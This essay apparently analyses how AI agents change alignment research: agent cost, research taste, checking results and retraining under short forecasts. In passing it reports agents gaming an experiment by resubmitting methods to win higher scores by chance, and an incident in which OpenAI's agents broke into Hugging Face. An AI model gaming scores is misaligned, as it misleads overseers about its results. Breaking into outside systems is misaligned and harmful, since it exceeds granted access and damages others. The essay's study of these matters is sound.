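*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence that agents can do alignment research. In its experiment, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each kind for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw its scores on three to five public tests, and tried again. A method did not count if it made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

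For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, in 6.4 hours on average.

The comparison gives the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Each agent could learn from its results, while the researchers had one attempt they could not revise. The agents' score is also the best of about 150, so some of it is luck. For the claim that research taste is scarce, a more important result is that agents did no better in 30 further runs that started from a researcher's idea than in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

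"Well-characterized" in the title means somebody has already described the failure and built tests for it. That excludes failures nobody has thought of and those too rare for ordinary tests to find. Failures that appear only after an AI system has worked for days are also much harder for agents, because they can't try hundreds of methods if every trial takes that long. The experiment also excludes two central alignment problems, supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors and getting a model to reveal what it knows. Neither has an agreed score for agents to improve. For the ten failures, people had already done much of the difficult thinking when they decided what counted as deception and how to measure it.

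### What AI labour costs

Each agent in the experiment cost about $4 an hour in model fees, and the researchers earned $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours therefore cost $960, plus training compute, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

Agents cost far more when researchers use them all day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) valued the median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day. Over 250 working days, that is $600,000 a year, twice the $300,000 salary in the earlier estimates. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth of agents a day, or $5.75 million a year. These figures are based on list prices, so OpenAI's own costs are probably lower.

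OpenAI estimates that in October, agents completed without help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success depended heavily on the kind of work, with rates of 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over, rather than from better agents.

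OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about what the agents were worth to them. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median respondent would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Taken literally, this means that six people with agents are worth ten without them. At the median level of use, agents for six people cost $3.6 million a year and replace four researchers, so they save money only if each researcher costs more than $900,000 a year. Researchers may cost that much at OpenAI, once shares are included, but not at a nonprofit that pays $300,000. A nonprofit could use agents more sparingly, though, and would presumably start with the tasks agents do best.

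Heavy use of agents also makes money a larger part of what a weak agenda costs. A researcher who earns $300,000 and uses $600,000 of agents a year costs $900,000, so a funder that cut such a position on a weak agenda would save three times the salary. If all of the roughly 770 technical researchers implied by McAleese's growth rate used that much, the agents would cost $462 million a year, nearly half of what Coefficient Giving expected to direct from Good Ventures to AI work of every kind in 2026.

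A funder can also save money for later, which it can't do with a researcher's time. In Forethought's podcast episode *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss why it could be valuable to spend philanthropic money on AI labour during an intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development. If so, a grant spent on a weak agenda today could have bought better research from AI later. At the 14% annual discount rate implied by 80,000 Hours' 2017 survey, saving for a year makes sense if AI labour becomes at least 14% better value in that time, which seems likely at the current pace.

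### Choosing problems and checking results

The hiring managers and research leads whom Teichman interviewed for MATS Research expected agents to make senior people more valuable. They said that experienced engineers notice and fix badly designed AI-written code, while junior engineers often accept it and somebody has to rewrite it later. They expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out other people's plans and more people with research taste who can direct AI systems. These predictions date from late 2025, and MATS had not formally checked how well its 2024 predictions had held up.

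OpenAI's researchers use agents in much the way those employers describe. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, the company's September report found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did little high-level planning, and staff interviewed for the November report criticised their research judgement. OpenAI also hasn't needed fewer people for safety work so far. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI researchers' contributions to safety and alignment, measured in workweeks, rose 77% between January and September, the largest absolute rise of any research area the company tracked. OpenAI linked the rise to new hires, transfers from other teams and the aftermath of July's incident, in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

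Models are also poor at judging safety research. In the TASTE test, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on which of two proposals was better 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Almost all the models Baig and colleagues tested scored close enough to 50% that they could have been guessing. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, which implies that it agreed on only about four of the 18 pairs in which they answered the same question. Models may pay too much attention to how well a proposal answers its question, and too little to whether the research is worth doing. But the test measures agreement with researchers, so a model with better judgement than theirs could also score badly.

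The models' own proposals have a similar weakness. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals using only literature available in 2025. In a blind comparison, experts judged some of them against papers that people published in 2026. The AI proposals did worst on expected chance of success, and those whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst of all. So the models were probably not finding good opportunities that people had missed.

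But research taste also includes designing and interpreting experiments, and AI can already beat experts at this. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight research problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The models and experts could only describe experiments, which a separate AI agent carried out, so coding skill made no difference. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the score of the best expert on each problem with less than half the computing and at about a thirtieth of the cost.

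Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves and made results quick and easy to check, so their experiment doesn't show that AI can decide which problems matter. But it does mean that a researcher whose main strength is designing good experiments towards a clear target is already much less scarce than one who can say what the target should be.

Someone also has to check what the agents produce. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that many important alignment tasks are too vague for anyone to supervise well. People and agents could then miss the same errors and conclude that a dangerous system is safe, even if no AI tries to mislead them. Checking is much easier in mathematics. The day after OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.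 In alignment, a mistaken assumption about how a future AI system will behave could go unnoticed for years.

Chen and colleagues found that agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same method in case it scored higher by chance. They caught the cheating with other AI systems, which suggests that AI can do some of the checking. But they note that their agents were not trying hard to escape detection.

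### What cheap execution does to a weak agenda

Suppose that two senior researchers and eight juniors work on a weak agenda, and agents take over everything the juniors do. The agenda's opportunity cost falls by less than its headcount does, because the eight who leave were the easiest to replace, and the two who stay are the ones who can choose problems and supervise others.

AI agents increase what the two senior researchers on the weak agenda could contribute elsewhere. Each might have overseen four projects a year before agents, and can oversee twenty now that agents run the experiments. If a project is worth 1 unit on the weak agenda and 5 on a stronger one, the field used to lose 16 units a year for each senior researcher on the weak agenda, and now loses 80. The loss would be smaller if the stronger agenda soon ran out of good projects, or if the two researchers lacked the judgement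 to run projects there.

AI labour also strengthens the case for continuing a few unusual approaches as insurance, since one enthusiast with agents can do what once took a small team. This works best if the enthusiast's skills are of little use elsewhere. Agents left to themselves may not provide much variety. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic form of training. A funder who wants variety may therefore need to ask for it. When agents had to propose something more original, they did at least as well on the scores they were trying to improve.

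Agents can also help a weak research agenda produce many more papers without making AI any safer. Wentworth's Bob, who keeps his funding because he has some results to show, could have ten times as many results. Funders would then need more time from good judges to see that the results didn't matter.

### Which agendas AI can speed up

How much agents help depends on how much of the work they can do. Suppose they can do a share *e* of a researcher's work and do it *a* times as fast. Her output then rises by a factor of

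**1 / (1 − *e* + *e*/*a*)**

If AI agents do 80% of a researcher's work ten times as fast, she produces 3.6 times as much. If they can do only 20% of it, she produces 1.2 times as much, and even infinitely fast agents would raise that to 1.25. An experimental agenda that was half as valuable per researcher as a theoretical one could therefore overtake it if agents can do more of its work, even if its problems became no more important.

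This assumes that the agents need the researcher for the rest of the work. If they can do all of it alone, the agenda speeds up but she adds almost nothing. On the ten failures that Chen and colleagues studied, agents can already do nearly all of the work alone once somebody has built the tests. A very useful agenda can therefore be a weak choice for another researcher, because one more person makes little difference to it. The best use of a person may be to define a new failure and build tests for it, so that agents can start work.

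Agents help most with work that can be scored quickly and reliably, so whether they speed up the strong agendas depends on who is right about which agendas are strong. Someone who shares Shlegeris's preference for practical work has reason to be hopeful, because much control research uses simulated attacks that give a score, and Chen and colleagues suggest setting agents to work on such tests. Wentworth would expect agents to do enormous amounts of research on problems that are easy to study while neglecting the ones that decide whether humanity survives.

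Agent foundations may be easier to automate than this suggests, because much of it is mathematics. OpenAI's October release of mathematical results included formal versions of many of the proofs, according to The Rundown AI. If a theorist spends months trying to prove something, agents could save most of that time. But a proof can't show that a definition of "goal" or "agent" captures what matters in a real AI system, and choosing such definitions is a large part of the work. If AI learns to choose them well too, even Soares's 25-year blocks of serial research could become much shorter, and the case for protecting a theorist's long career on one problem would weaken.

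### Retraining when AI may soon do the research

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term roughly means AI good enough that an AI company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. If human research stops mattering then, someone who spends a year learning a new agenda may have almost no time to use what they learned.

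Suppose she produces nothing while retraining, then works at full strength, and ignore displacement and supervision. If retraining takes *r* years, moving is worthwhile only if the time left is longer than

***r* × *s* / (*s* − *w*)**

where *s* and *w* are again marginal output on the strong and weak agendas. With *s* = 5 and *w* = 1, a year of retraining needs at least 15 months to pay off. From early December 2026 to the end of 2027 is about 13 months, so she should stay where she is. If she could retrain in three months, she would need less than four months in all, and moving would still be an excellent idea. With a smaller advantage, *s* = 1.5, three months of retraining takes nine months to pay off.

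Short forecasts therefore favour moves between similar agendas, such as interpretability and evaluations, over moves into agent foundations. They also favour keeping a team together while changing its work, as Google DeepMind and Anthropic did with interpretability. This year's fellows would need years to become supervisors, so current supervisors' time in 2027 becomes especially valuable.

A forecast that is only probable is a much weaker reason not to retrain. Suppose there is an 80% chance that human research stops mattering at the end of 2027 and a 20% chance that it matters for five more years. With *s* = 5 and *w* = 1, a researcher who retrains for a year produces 4.3 units on average, and one who stays produces 1.9. Nearly all of the difference comes from the longer case, because it contains most of the working time. A researcher should stay only if a year's work before the short deadline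 is worth more than about six times as much as a year's work in the longer case. That could be true, since alignment research would be urgent if very capable AI were a year away, but it is a strong assumption.

These forecasts can also change faster than people can retrain. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, then gave a superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The November change followed METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. That estimate did not come from a controlled experiment, and it measured progress on clearly defined tasks.

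Lifland and Kokotajlo have also overestimated the pace of AI progress before, in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress that they helped write. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By November, however, they calculated that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

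Even if the forecast for 2027 is right, people may still have useful work to do. Its definition compares a team of AIs with a team of people, and a mixed team could do better than either. Human alignment researchers would probably remain useful longest in deciding which problems matter and whether an answer can be trusted. If human work matters for two years longer than the forecast suggests, a researcher who needs a year to retrain has time to make the move worthwhile.
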